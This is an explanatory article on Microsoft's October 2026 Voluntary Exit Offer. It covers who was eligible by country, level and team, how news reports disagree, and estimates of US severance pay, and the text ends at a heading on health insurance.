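# Microsoft's October 2026 Voluntary Exit Offer: who was eligible and what the terms were

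## What did Microsoft announce on 26 October 2026?

On Monday 26 October 2026, Microsoft employees received a memo from Amy Coleman, the company's chief people officer, introducing a programme called the Voluntary Exit Offer. The offer let some employees in Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States choose to leave with severance. Microsoft also published the memo on its official blog under the title "Introducing a Voluntary Exit Offer". About 60,000 people were eligible. They had until the first week of December to accept, and those who did would leave on 31 December, according to Herrera (2026), *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, published in Fortune the day the offer was announced.

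Microsoft cut more than 15,000 jobs in 2025, nearly all of them in rounds of 6,000 in May and 9,000 in July, according to *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026), a report for the trade publication CRN. On 6 July 2026 the company cut around 4,800 more, about 2.1% of its global workforce, mostly in its commercial business and in Xbox, its games division. Coleman announced those cuts in *The latest in our company transformation* and told staff that more than 30% of eligible employees had taken the Voluntary Retirement Program, a spring offer to long-serving US staff. Coleman also said Microsoft would keep exploring "similar approaches", and the October offer was the next one.

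### Buyouts, severance, vesting and levels

Most news reports called the offer a buyout, which means an employer offers money and benefits to workers who agree to give up their jobs. Unlike in a layoff, managers decide only who is eligible, and those workers choose whether to leave. The company may therefore lose people its managers wanted to keep.

Employers accept that risk partly because layoffs carry their own risks. Domenique Camacho Moran, an employment lawyer at Farrell Fritz, explained the trade-off to Fortune (2026) in April, when Microsoft was preparing its spring programme. A company that lays people off may have to evaluate each employee's skills and performance to protect itself against lawsuits. A buyout lets it cut jobs while treating loyal workers decently and sparing them dismissal. The word "voluntary" describes only how a person leaves, and the employer may or may not fill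 the post afterwards.

Severance is what an employer gives departing workers on top of the wages they have already earned. The main part is usually weeks or months of base pay (salary without bonus or stock). Microsoft has a standard severance package for people it lays off, which it described publicly when it announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023. In *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* (2023), Microsoft promised US staff severance pay it called above-market, six months of health coverage, six months of continued stock vesting, help finding new work, and 60 days' notice. Terms elsewhere would follow each country's employment law. Health coverage is included because many Americans get their medical insurance through their employer and can lose it along with the job.

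Those durations are from 2023 and may not apply to the 2026 offer, though the package's components had hardly changed. In OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026), by Monica Nickelsburg of the public radio station KUOW, a Microsoft spokesperson described the standard package as base pay for a period based on tenure, plus stock, health care and career planning services.

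Technology companies often pay people partly in shares, which they promise at the start and hand over in instalments. In an invented example, Microsoft promises an engineer 400 shares, with 100 arriving every August for four years. Each batch "vests" when it arrives, which means the engineer then owns it. An engineer who resigns between the first and second batches normally forfeits the other 300 shares.

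Continued vesting softens that loss, because for a set period after the departure the batches keep arriving as if the person still worked there. How much it is worth depends on the calendar. With six months of it, someone who left on 31 December would collect every share due by the end of June, but our engineer, whose next batch falls in August, would get nothing. (Nickelsburg's story has "stock options granted over time" in the list of benefits. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, which is a different thing, and since Herrera has "continued stock vesting" from the company, the radio version is probably just loose wording.)

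A level is an employee's grade on Microsoft's internal scale. Entry-level staff start at 59, according to a second Fortune report, *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026). The October offer stopped at level 70, which is high but not the top. Microsoft told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that level 70 includes general managers and some vice presidents, but not corporate vice presidents (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft buyouts*, The Next Web). Several outlets shortened this to "up to vice president", which is roughly right, though Microsoft has more than one kind of vice president.

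### The wording of the memo

Microsoft often publishes its staff memos about jobs, as it did with the announcements of January 2023 and July 2026. In the summer of 2025 it published *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (Nadella, 2025), which opens with the job eliminations that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said had been "weighing heavily" on him. Executives who write these memos know that reporters and shareholders will read them the same day. Coleman's memo went out two days before Microsoft's quarterly results.

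The memo gives few details. Coleman described the offer as voluntary and time-limited, and wrote that it came with "financial support and career planning resources". It was open to "eligible employees in participating teams" in the four countries, at level 70 and below. Employees who met the country and level requirements could still be excluded, because the leaders of each part of the company chose whether to make the offer available to their own people. Coleman explained that participation "varies based on each business’s priorities, customer commitments and workforce needs".

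She gave two reasons for the offer. It would let employees who were already thinking about a future elsewhere leave "now with support", and it would give participating organisations, meaning large divisions within Microsoft, "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs".

That second phrase is the closest Coleman came to stating the employer's own interest. A division can adapt by shrinking, or by filling the vacated posts with people who have different skills. Journalists interpreted it both ways. Nickelsburg opens by describing the offer as an effort to reduce headcount further, while a spokesperson told John that Microsoft did not intend to make its workforce significantly smaller. Coleman's wording doesn't show which account is right.

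The rest of the memo is tentative, which leaves Microsoft free to repeat, change or drop the offer. Coleman wrote that the offer "builds on what we learned" from the spring retirement programme, and added: "The Voluntary Exit Offer is new for us. We’ll learn from it." She said the company would also keep helping people build new skills and, where it made sense, find other jobs inside Microsoft, since there was "no one-size-fits-all approach" for every team or employee.

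The story that OPB carried introduces Coleman correctly but then credits two quotations from the memo to "Hood". Amy Hood is Microsoft's chief financial officer. The reports by Millward and John credit the same words to Coleman, so the attribution to Hood is a mistake.

### What Coleman left out, and who supplied it

Coleman did not say how many people were eligible, which teams were taking part or how much the offer paid, and she did not mention AI. Public information on these points came from other sources, which vary in reliability.

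The memo is Microsoft's own text, and anyone can check a quotation against it. A Microsoft spokesperson's answers also commit the company, but readers mostly get them in a reporter's paraphrase, and two reporters can paraphrase the same answer differently. Other information comes from people who spoke to journalists without being named. The journalist normally knows who they are and how they got the information, but readers don't, so they have to rely on the outlet's judgement.

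Bloomberg was the first to publish the figure of 60,000, according to Stan. Microsoft confirmed it the same morning to Todd Bishop of GeekWire, who reported it in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer* (Bishop, 2026). The company also confirmed it to CRN that afternoon and to Fortune later in the week.

Some coverage was out of date. *Microsoft sends voluntary exit offer to employees*, from Telecompaper, attributes the figure to media reports rather than to Microsoft. *Microsoft gives eligible employees an exit option* (Malinga, 2026), published by the South African site ITWeb a day after the announcement, quotes Coleman as saying that "Microsoft has not disclosed how many employees qualify for the programme". A chief people officer is unlikely to say this about her own company, and the sentence reads like the reporter's own, put in quotation marks by mistake. The memo did not give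 the number, but Microsoft had given it to the press by then.

The evidence for which teams were included is weaker. Microsoft told GeekWire that its sales organisation and some engineering groups and corporate functions were not taking part, but this did not establish which other teams were. Unnamed sources told Emma Roth and Tom Warren of The Verge that the participating teams included Xbox and the group behind Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Reuters and Bloomberg each had a similar list from one person familiar with the matter. The agreement between the three newsrooms is only limited confirmation, because they may have spoken to the same people. Microsoft had not published a list when John wrote on 30 October.

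When asked about money, Microsoft mostly compared the package to standard severance. Bishop's report called it "equivalent" to standard severance, Nickelsburg's called it "comparable", and Herrera's called it "consistent with" it. These are presumably three versions of one statement from the press office, but they don't mean quite the same thing, and an employee would want to know which was accurate. Herrera also obtained a specific figure, a minimum of eight weeks' pay in the United States.

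The exact terms existed in writing, but Microsoft did not post the documents on its blog. Telecompaper reported that eligible employees received an email about the offer, and Malinga adds that it linked to an explanation of their terms. On the day, the public knew less about the terms of the voluntary offer than it had about those of the compulsory cuts of January 2023, when Microsoft specified the months of health coverage and vesting in its announcement.

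The October memo's most conspicuous omission is AI, which Coleman had addressed directly in July. She wrote then that the eliminated roles "are not being replaced by AI", but also that AI was changing how work gets done. Millward noticed that the October memo included no similar statement. A spokesperson told KUOW that AI was not driving the buyout programmes, while many reporters were covering the offer alongside Microsoft's heavy spending on AI data centres.

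This denial deserves less weight than the confirmation that 60,000 employees were eligible. Microsoft can count its eligible employees, and they would have noticed if the count was badly wrong, but a motive is much harder for outsiders to check. The denial is also narrow, because a company with no plan to replace departing employees with software can still welcome the savings on salaries while it pays for data centres.

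## Which employees were eligible?

To qualify for the Voluntary Exit Offer, an employee had to work in Canada, India, the United Kingdom or the United States, be at level 70 or below, and belong to a participating team. These conditions come from Coleman's memo, which Microsoft published. Microsoft told reporters separately that age, length of service and performance did not affect eligibility.

### The three conditions

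The spring retirement programme covered only US staff. The October offer added three countries, covering what Coleman called "participating teams in Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States". Taken literally, the phrase refers to the team's location, but a large team can have members in a dozen countries. Reporters understood it to mean the country where the employee works, which fits a spokesperson's statement to Herrera that the terms would vary with each country's labour laws. An engineer in Ireland with a manager in Redmond almost certainly got no offer, while an Indian citizen employed in Redmond would count as a US employee.

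The level condition had a ceiling and no floor. Anyone from the bottom of the scale up to level 70 met it.

Team membership was the hardest condition for an employee to predict. Each organisation's leaders chose which teams to include, so one person could qualify while another at the same level in the same building did not. Microsoft emailed those who qualified, so employees did not have to work it out themselves.

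### Where level 70 falls

News reports give enough information to outline Microsoft's job levels around level 70, though none lists them all. The entry level is 59, and the spring programme went up to level 67, according to OPB. *Microsoft Offers Voluntary Exit To 60,000 Employees* (MK, 2026), published in the Indian newspaper Daily Pioneer, describes the same spring cut-off as "senior director level and below", so a senior director is at about level 67.

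The October offer went three levels higher, which brought in general managers and some vice presidents.

| Level | Who is there | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Entry-level staff | John |
| About 67 | Senior directors; the top of the spring programme | OPB and MK, read together |
| Up to 70 | General managers and some vice presidents; the top of the October offer | Stan, from Microsoft's answers to GeekWire |
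| Above 70 | Corporate vice presidents | Inferred from the same answers |

The severance formula may indicate a boundary between levels 67 and 68, because it has one rule for level 64 and below, another for levels 65 to 67, and a different kind of payment at level 68. MK took these bands from India Today, which took them from Business Insider's review of the offer documents, so the Daily Pioneer got them third-hand. The bands fit the other evidence, since 68 is the first level above the spring cut-off.

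Eligibility depended on an employee's level, and a title is only a rough guide to level. Only some people with vice-president titles fell within the limit, so a vice president had to check their level number to know whether they qualified. *Microsoft's 60,000 Worker Buyout Adds to H-1B Visa Uncertainty*, a Newsweek report (Blake, 2026), blurs this distinction by describing eligible workers as being at "the vice president level and below". Bishop's headline uses the safer wording "including some execs".

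Microsoft's vice presidents, corporate vice presidents and executive vice presidents also hold different ranks, despite their similar titles. Coleman is an executive vice president, as was Ryan Roslansky, the former LinkedIn chief executive whose departure Herrera mentions in the same article as the buyouts. Roslansky had announced his departure before the offer existed, and executive vice presidents were presumably too senior to take it anyway.

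### Age, service and performance

According to MK, Microsoft told CNBC that the offer had no age or tenure requirement and that performance was not a factor. Stan reports the same answer, and Bishop's summary confirms the part about age and tenure. Length of service did affect how much a person would receive.

The number 70 meant different things in the spring and October programmes. The spring programme required an employee's age and years of service to add up to at least 70, so someone aged 50 with 20 years at Microsoft met the requirement exactly. In October, 70 was a grade, and age and years of service did not affect eligibility.

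Performance did not affect eligibility, so both a manager's best engineer and someone with poor reviews could take the offer. It is unclear from Microsoft's short answer what happened to employees who were already facing dismissal or had resigned the week before.

Bloomberg calculated in *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) that about 8,750 people were eligible in the spring. Nearly seven times as many were eligible in October, even though Microsoft excluded whole divisions. The pool grew partly because Microsoft dropped the age-and-service rule and included more countries and levels.

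### Why headlines gave different fractions

Microsoft employed about 223,000 people on 30 June 2026, 5,000 fewer than a year earlier. Millward cites the company's annual report for the figure. Dividing 60,000 by 223,000 gives about 27%.

Headline writers rounded the eligible share, 27%, in both directions. OPB, Bishop and Stan all gave it as a quarter. Herrera's headline said "nearly 30%", although the article itself gives 27%, and four days later John, also writing for Fortune, called the same group "roughly a quarter". They all used the same data. Exactly a quarter of the workforce would be 55,750 people, 4,250 fewer than were eligible, and 30% would be 66,900, or 6,900 more. "A quarter" is therefore closer than "30%", and Blake's "more than a quarter" is more accurate still.

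The June headcount was almost four months old by the time of the offer, and Microsoft had announced 4,800 job cuts in between. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that the workforce was by then closer to 220,000. Using that figure, the share is still 27%. A decimal place would be false precision because the 60,000 is also rounded.

A bigger limitation is that the 27% is a share of all Microsoft employees, including those in countries where the offer did not exist. Working out the share eligible in each country would require a breakdown of the 60,000 by country, but Herrera, Millward and OPB all give only a combined total for the four countries.

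Most of Microsoft's American employees were almost certainly not eligible. Bloomberg put the US workforce at 125,000 in June 2025, the only national headcount in the coverage. The 60,000 eligible people would have made up 48% of that number even if all of them had worked in the United States, and some worked in the other three countries. The US workforce may have shrunk since June 2025, but probably not by enough to change this.

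The four countries' combined workforce must be larger than Microsoft's US workforce and smaller than its worldwide total, so between 27% and about half of employees in those countries were eligible. The range can't be narrowed much without headcounts for Canada, India and the United Kingdom.

That leaves roughly 163,000 people who could not take the offer. Some worked in countries it did not cover, and others in teams that did not take part. A much smaller number must have been too senior. Microsoft's public answers do not include a count for each reason, so the total is weak evidence of how selective the divisions were.

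The 60,000 were employees who could choose to leave, and Blake points out that Microsoft was not laying them off. Some commentary treated the figure as a number of jobs at risk. In the same article, Alex Beene, who teaches financial literacy at the University of Tennessee at Martin, described it to Blake as "60,000 positions".

### Three invented employees

Suppose that one organisation inside Microsoft has decided to take part, and that all three of the following people work in it.

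Meera is 29, a level 61 engineer in Hyderabad who joined in March 2026. She is eligible because India is on the list of eligible countries, her level is well below 70, and her team is participating. Her seven months of service would keep the payment small but don't disqualify her. She would not have qualified in the spring because of her country and her age and service.

Declan does the same kind of work at level 63 in Dublin and has been with Microsoft for 22 years. He is not eligible because Ireland is not one of the four countries, and neither his long service nor sharing a manager with Meera changes that. If he had transferred to the London office the year before, he would have met all three conditions.

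Ruth is a corporate vice president in Redmond. She meets the country and team conditions but is above level 70, so she can't take the offer. She may have decided that her organisation would take part. One of her deputies, a general manager at level 69, could accept.

Moving Meera to a team that stayed out would make her ineligible too, with no change to her job, her level or her city.

### Leave, visas, fixed-term contracts and subsidiaries

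The published conditions and the main news reports don't establish whether several groups of employees were eligible. Microsoft may have addressed these groups in the offer documents or in answers to staff.

People on parental or medical leave are still employees, so on the published wording they would qualify like anyone else. The reports by Herrera, Millward and OPB don't mention leave or suggest that Microsoft excluded people who were away from work when the emails went out.

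Visa holders have received more attention because Microsoft made the offer during a public dispute with the Trump administration over foreign workers. Many of the company's foreign staff in the United States hold an H-1B, a temporary, employer-sponsored work visa. Blake describes the dispute at length but reports no rule excluding visa holders, so an H-1B worker in a participating team appears to have been eligible on the same terms as an American colleague.

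Accepting could be much riskier for that worker, however, because someone whose right to stay depends on a job at Microsoft needs a new sponsor, or another legal basis for staying, once the job ends. On 8 October the Labor Department had also suspended Microsoft from PERM, the certification programme employers use when they sponsor foreign workers for permanent residence. Microsoft could still use H-1B visas, but the suspension could affect whether a worker hoping for a green card wanted to remain at the company.

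It is unclear how many of the 60,000 were in this position. Blake reports that Microsoft had 6,258 H-1B approvals in the 2025 fiscal year, the third-highest total in the government data, behind Amazon and Meta. That figure counts approvals in a single year, not the visa holders on Microsoft's staff. Microsoft said that 80% of its roughly 6,000 petitions were to extend or change the status of people it already employed, while CNBC analyzed the approvals and found that about two-thirds were for existing employees.

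The evidence is thinner for part-time and fixed-term staff, who may or may not have been eligible. Blake describes the 223,000 as full-time employees, but this concerns how Microsoft counts its workforce and doesn't show who received an offer. Agency workers appear to have been ineligible, because another company employs them and Coleman's memo made the offer to Microsoft employees.

It is also unclear whether employees of subsidiaries were eligible. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, but neither is among the participating or excluded teams that MK lists from The Verge's reporting. The level condition might also be hard to apply to subsidiaries, because one with its own grading scale would have no level 70 in Microsoft's sense.

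The 223,000 probably includes LinkedIn and GitHub employees, because annual reports normally count the staff of subsidiaries. If those employees could not take the offer, the eligible share of the rest of Microsoft's workforce was somewhat higher than 27%.

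## Which teams were included and which were left out?

The leaders of Microsoft's businesses decided whether their own teams would take part in the Voluntary Exit Offer, and Coleman's memo did not list the teams they chose. The fullest list comes from unnamed sources, who told The Verge that Xbox, Copilot and Windows took part, while security, marketing and the commercial business stayed out. Microsoft confirmed less, telling GeekWire that its sales organisation and some engineering groups and corporate functions were not taking part.

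### How leaders chose

Coleman wrote that participation depended on business priorities, customer commitments and workforce needs. She did not define these, which leaves leaders a lot of discretion. Customer commitments are probably the most concrete. If Microsoft has promised a bank a dedicated team of support engineers for two years, the leader responsible has a reason not to pay those engineers to leave in December. Workforce needs could mean that a team has too many people, too few, or people with the wrong skills. Business priorities could justify either excluding an important team to avoid losing anyone or including it to make room for new hires.

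Leaders could apparently also include some of their teams and leave out others. The memo, which Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees* reproduces, opens with "eligible employees within participating organizations", but Coleman also refers to participating teams. The Verge's sources described three organisations that joined while some of their teams stayed out.

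Because performance did not affect eligibility, a leader who included a team could not exclude its best people from the offer. Managers could still use pay to try to keep them. In the spring, Coleman had given managers more freedom to adjust high performers' stock awards separately from their cash bonuses, according to Gadget Hacks, a technology site relaying a report by The Next Web.

### The teams on The Verge's list

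*Microsoft offers voluntary exit program to employees in 4 countries* (Aydogan, 2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, repeats The Verge's list. Human Resources Director's *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 staff as AI costs mount* (2026) gives a shorter list that Reuters got from one source. The table combines the two lists. Its descriptions summarise each group's usual work and don't come from either list.

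| Group | What it does | The Verge | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Experiences | Builds AI features into everyday software, judging by its name | In | In |
| Copilot | Makes Microsoft's AI assistant | In | In |
| CoreAI | Makes the platform and tools developers use to build AI software | In | Not mentioned |
| Windows + Devices | Makes the Windows operating system and Surface computers | In | In |
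| Xbox | Makes video games and consoles | In | In |
| Finance | Handles budgets, accounts and reporting to investors | In | In |
| Human resources | Handles hiring, pay and staff policy | In | In |
| Cloud + AI | Runs Azure, the cloud computing service | Partly in | Not mentioned |
| MicrosoftAI | Develops the company's own AI models | Partly in | Not mentioned |
| Corporate, external and legal affairs | Does legal work and deals with governments | Partly in | Not mentioned |
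| Marketing | Promotes the company and its products | Out | Out |
| Commercial business | Sells to companies and public bodies | Out | Out |
| Discovery and quantum | Makes AI tools for scientific research and develops quantum computers | Out | Not mentioned |
| Security | Makes security products and protects Microsoft's own systems | Out | Out |

The Verge's list and Reuters' list, as reported by Human Resources Director, agree on all nine groups that appear in both. The other five appear only on The Verge's list, so the evidence for them is weaker. Human Resources Director introduces Reuters' participating divisions with the word "including", so CoreAI's absence from them doesn't mean that it was left out of the offer.

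The entries for the three groups that only partly participated are the least useful to employees. For example, neither list shows which parts of Cloud + AI joined, so an Azure engineer could find out only from Microsoft whether their team was included.

Even when a whole group was included, its employees still had to meet the country and level conditions. Staff at Xbox's French studio, Arkane Lyon, did not qualify because France was not one of the four eligible countries. Xbox had recently extended a staff consultation there while it looked for a partner to finish the game Blade, according to Output Lag's *Xbox staff are among 60,000 Microsoft employees offered a buyout* (2026).

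Microsoft moved GitHub into CoreAI in 2025, so GitHub's employees may have been eligible along with the rest of that group, unless Microsoft treated the subsidiary differently.

The offer documents may contain a more authoritative description of the teams. Human Resources Director cites guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination. Under that guidance, an employer that offers a group of workers extra money to resign and give up legal claims must tell those aged 40 and over, in writing, which group the programme covers and what made people eligible. If Microsoft asked its US staff to give up legal claims, the paperwork should therefore describe the group, though it might do so for one organisation at a time.

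### Where the accounts differ

The accounts disagree mainly about whether all of a function stayed out or only some of it.

| Account | Sales | Marketing | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, to GeekWire | Out | Not named, but some corporate functions out | Some groups out |
| OPB | Out | Out | Some teams out |
| The Verge's sources | Commercial business out | Out | Security, and discovery and quantum, out; others partly in |
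| Reuters' source | Commercial business out | Out | Security out |
| CNBC's source | Some teams out | Some teams out | Some teams out |
| Agence France-Presse | Some staff out | Some staff out | Some data-centre staff out |

The best evidence on sales is Microsoft's own statement to GeekWire that the sales organisation was not participating. The company knows how it is organised, and it did not say that only "some" of sales was excluded. The Verge and Reuters are consistent with that statement. Millward repeated CNBC's looser version but added no new evidence.

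Marketing's status is less certain because Microsoft did not name it in its answer to GeekWire. OPB gives marketing as an example of the corporate services that stayed out, and The Verge and Reuters report that all of marketing stayed out. CNBC's source said only that some marketing teams had decided against taking part. Most readers would take that to mean other marketing teams had joined, but it would also be true if none had.

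Both versions could be right if marketing staff work in more than one part of the company. For example, if Xbox employs its own people to promote games, they would have been included with the rest of Xbox, while staff in the central marketing organisation would not. This is a guess, as none of the accounts mentions such an arrangement.

The Verge's list is consistent with Microsoft's phrases "some engineering groups" and "corporate functions." It excludes security and the discovery and quantum group, which both employ engineers. Among corporate functions, it includes finance, human resources and part of the legal group, but excludes marketing. Microsoft did not confirm these individual groups, though, and quite different lists would also fit its description.

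The evidence that data-centre staff were excluded is weaker, and it is safer to say that some were excluded than that all were. Agence France-Presse reported that the excluded groups included some people working on data centres. *What Are The Details Of The Voluntary Exit Package*, Kanchwala's article for India's Free Press Journal, uses nearly the same words and attributes them only to reports, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. Output Lag, a small gaming site, drops the "some" and lists data centres as excluded in a summary box, but the article itself doesn't include them in its list of excluded divisions.

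It also fits with Cloud + AI being only partly included, since Azure runs in those data centres and many of the people who build and operate them probably work in that group. Microsoft's capital expenditure was $41 billion in the quarter that ended in June, according to Herrera. Leaders had a clear reason to leave those workers out of the offer, because a company building at that rate can't easily spare them.

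### What the inclusion of AI teams shows

The offer reportedly included some of Microsoft's AI staff, even though the company was spending heavily on AI. According to sources cited by The Verge and Reuters, people in AI Experiences and those working on Copilot, the company's best-known AI product, could take severance and leave. The Verge reported that CoreAI was also included.

It may still have shielded some of them. MicrosoftAI, which develops models, included only some of its teams. Those it left out could have been its model researchers, but could equally have been support staff whose managers were short of people.

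The names of the groups are also a poor guide to who works on AI. In 2024 Microsoft introduced personal computers with Copilot built into Windows, according to ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story. So some employees in Windows + Devices are presumably AI engineers, while a group with "AI" in its name will include people who plan budgets or test ordinary software.

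Including the Copilot group doesn't show that Microsoft wanted it to shrink. Suppose 40 people in a hypothetical group of 1,000 accept the offer. The group shrinks to 960 if its leader replaces none of them, stays the same size if the leader hires 40 people with different skills, and grows if the leader hires 60. The offer is the same in each case, so an outsider would need to see later hiring, or a target set beforehand, to know which outcome the leader intended.

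Microsoft apparently had no company-wide target for the number of departures, according to a CNBC source cited by Human Resources Director. Microsoft also said that the programme did not signal a need for fewer people, according to Kanchwala. That statement is weak evidence, because a company that wanted to shrink would have reason to say the same thing to avoid alarming the staff it meant to keep.

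The low uptake Microsoft seemed to expect is more persuasive. When Herrera asked how many people would accept, a spokesperson pointed to rates of 3% to 5% at other large technology companies. The offer would have been a poor way for a leader to make the Copilot team much smaller urgently, since probably only a few people would leave and the leader could not choose which. It would have been more useful to a leader who wanted a modest reduction or a few vacancies to fill.

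The Verge described the programme's purpose differently, reporting that it would let Microsoft reduce its workforce without another round of layoffs, according to Aydogan. That may be true of Microsoft as a whole but not of every participating team. For example, Finance could leave its vacancies empty while Copilot filled all of its own.

### Xbox and the risk of further layoffs

The evidence that leaders wanted a smaller team is strongest for Xbox, though most of it is unrelated to the offer. Xbox had already lost many jobs in the July cuts, and Herrera describes the unit as struggling and hurting Microsoft's financial results. According to Aydogan, The Verge also cited a Fortune report that Xbox chief executive Asha Sharma was planning further layoffs.

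Xbox employees who turned down the offer could not assume that their jobs were safe. Output Lag reported on the day of the announcement that Microsoft had not disclosed how many Xbox employees were eligible or how many it expected to accept. Without those figures, nobody outside Microsoft could work out how much the offer might shrink the division.

Recent job cuts don't explain which groups took part, though, because the July layoffs also fell heavily on the commercial business, which stayed out. Its leaders may have thought that they had already cut enough, or that losing more salespeople would disrupt work for customers. The initial reports by Aydogan, Output Lag and Human Resources Director don't quote any division head on why a team joined or stayed out, so each team's reasons remain guesswork.

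Being excluded from the offer did not protect a team from layoffs. According to Kanchwala, Microsoft said that the offer was not a substitute for layoffs and did not rule them out. Windows Central raised the possibility of another round, pointing out that Microsoft had announced its retirement programme in April and layoffs in July, though one earlier case is weak evidence of a pattern. Security employees could not use the offer to leave with severance in December, and they had no guarantee of keeping their jobs if they stayed.

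## What did the offer pay in the United States?

According to Herrera, Microsoft promised US employees who took the Voluntary Exit Offer a package in line with its standard severance: at least eight weeks' pay, continued stock vesting, health care and career services. Stan reports that the pay depended on tenure and level.

Those answers left out the formula, but reporters had described the standard one in July, when Microsoft was laying people off. It gives a reasonable estimate of what most eligible US staff could expect in October.

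### The standard severance formula

*Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay* (Tilo, 2026), published by Human Resources Director, summarises the July terms reported by Business Insider. Laid-off employees at level 64 and below received one week of base pay for every six months of service, and those at levels 65 to 67 received two. Most people got at least 60 days' pay, and the maximum under this formula was 39 weeks' pay. Microsoft also paid for six months of health insurance and let stock vest for another six or twelve months. Executives at level 68 and above had a separate package.

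Applying this formula to the October offer is a fairly safe inference. Microsoft tied the offer to its standard severance package, which it had used less than four months earlier. The spring retirement programme had the same rates and 39-week cap, according to Avier Advisors' *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Program* (2026), a guide from a financial advice firm that works with Microsoft employees. The three bands also match the Daily Pioneer's third-hand account of the October documents.

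Only an October offer letter could confirm the rates. Microsoft could have changed one rate and still described the result as "equivalent", the word in Bishop's report. At least one number seems to have changed, because the minimum was 60 days' pay in July and eight weeks' pay in October.

The table uses the July rates with October's minimum.

| Level | Base pay for each six months of service | Minimum applies to | Pay reaches the 39-week cap after |
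|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and below | One week | People with less than 4 years | 19½ years |
| 65 to 67 | Two weeks | People with less than 2 years | About 10 years |
| 68 to 70 | Separate package | Not known | Not known |

The public formula doesn't cover the most senior people who could take the October offer. Even the July vesting terms applied only up to level 67, so a general manager at level 69 had to rely entirely on the offer documents.

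### Three worked examples

The employees and salaries here are invented, and the salaries are round numbers rather than Microsoft pay data.

| Level | Service | Weeks by the formula | Weeks paid | Salary | Payment before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 2 years | 4 | 8 | $140,000 | About $21,500 |
| 63 | 7 years | 14 | 14 | $180,000 | About $48,500 |
| 66 | 12 years | 48 | 39 | $230,000 | $172,500 |

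The level 63 employee gets one week of pay for each half-year of service, so seven years bring 14 weeks. A salary of $180,000 is about $3,460 a week, which makes the payment about $48,500.

The level 61 employee's four half-years would earn only four weeks' pay, but the minimum raises that to eight. The level 66 employee's 24 half-years, at two weeks each, would earn 48 weeks' pay. The cap removes nine of those weeks, worth almost $40,000, so this person's last two years at the company add nothing to the payment.

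After eight years, someone at level 64 would get 16 weeks' pay and someone at level 65 would get 32, and the difference in their salaries would widen the gap. Tilo's summary doesn't explain how Microsoft treats an incomplete half-year, which could change any of these figures by a week or two.

Tilo calls the Microsoft package more generous than those of other large companies that had recently made layoffs. The article's own figures only partly support this. Salesforce paid between nine and 30 weeks, so Microsoft's cap was higher but its floor was slightly lower. Meta paid 16 weeks plus two more for every year of service. On those terms our three employees would have received 20, 30 and 40 weeks' pay, which is more than Microsoft's formula gives any of them. Microsoft's cash payment comes out ahead of Meta's only for people at levels 65 to 67 with roughly nine to eleven years' service. (This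 compares cash alone. Stock and health insurance could change the order.)

All these payments are calculated from base pay only. For someone who earns a large part of their income in stock and bonuses, 39 weeks of base pay is much less than what they usually earn in nine months. People who took the spring programme also received their annual bonus in their last paycheck, according to Avier Advisors. They left at the start of July, just after completing a full Microsoft financial year, while someone leaving on 31 December would be halfway through one. Herrera and Stan don't mention a bonus in their reports, and it would be unwise to assume one.

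### Was the minimum part of the payment or an extra?

"A minimum of eight weeks' pay" most naturally means that Microsoft raises any smaller tenure payment to eight weeks' pay. But it could also mean that everyone gets eight weeks' pay plus the tenure payment. Our level 63 employee would get 14 weeks' pay under the first reading and 22 under the second, a difference of about $27,700.

The evidence suggests that eight weeks' pay was a minimum, not an addition to everyone's tenure payment. In the spring, The Seattle Times saw the terms on an internal HR site and reported one week's pay for every six months of service at level 64 and below, "with a minimum of eight weeks". GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*, which also drew on an internal document, gives the range of payments as eight to 39 weeks. If Microsoft had added eight weeks to every payment,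 the smallest would have been more than eight weeks.

July's layoff terms are harder to interpret because the 60-day minimum was also time spent on the payroll. HRKatha, an Indian human resources publication, reports severance of 60 days to 39 weeks. People Matters, another trade publication, reports 60 days on the payroll "with total severance extending to" 39 weeks. Both count the 60 days as part of the total.

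According to Avier Advisors, people in a standard Microsoft layoff often stay on the payroll for a time without working, which reduces the severance they get afterwards. *Severance Document Analysis with Claude AI* (2025), an anonymous guide apparently written by someone laid off in May 2025, suggests questions that colleagues could ask a chatbot about their paperwork, including one about the "reduction for my continuation period". The guide is thin evidence on its own, but it matches Avier's account.

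Microsoft does seem to have used an additive formula at some point. The American Bazaar (2026) reports, without giving dates, that past packages included 12 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. People at level 64 and below now get the same two weeks a year, so many of them would have received 12 weeks more under the older formula. Our level 63 employee would have received 26 weeks' pay instead of 14. Anyone who remembers a colleague's payment from an earlier layoff could easily overestimate this offer.

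### Why July's minimum was 60 days

The 60 days almost certainly come from the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or site closure. An employer can meet the requirement by telling people that their jobs are ending, sending them home and keeping them on the payroll for those 60 days, which is how July's terms worked.

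WARN's definition of a job loss leaves out voluntary departures and retirements, so the act did not require Microsoft to give 60 days' notice to people who chose to go. This probably explains why both of the year's voluntary programmes had a minimum of eight weeks, or 56 days, while the layoffs had 60. It also suggests that the figure Microsoft gave Herrera was exact and not a rounded version of July's. The four-day difference is worth roughly $1,500 to someone earning $140,000 a year.

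The law also affects when the money arrives. A laid-off employee at level 63 with seven years' service would have received the first 60 days of the 14 weeks' pay as ordinary paychecks and the remaining five and a half weeks or so as severance. In the spring programme, Microsoft paid a lump sum within 30 days of the departure date. If it did the same in October, a volunteer would earn normal wages until 31 December and then receive all 14 weeks' pay at once. The volunteer's severance cheque would be far bigger, but both would get 14 weeks' pay for time they did not work.

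### Health insurance and COBRA

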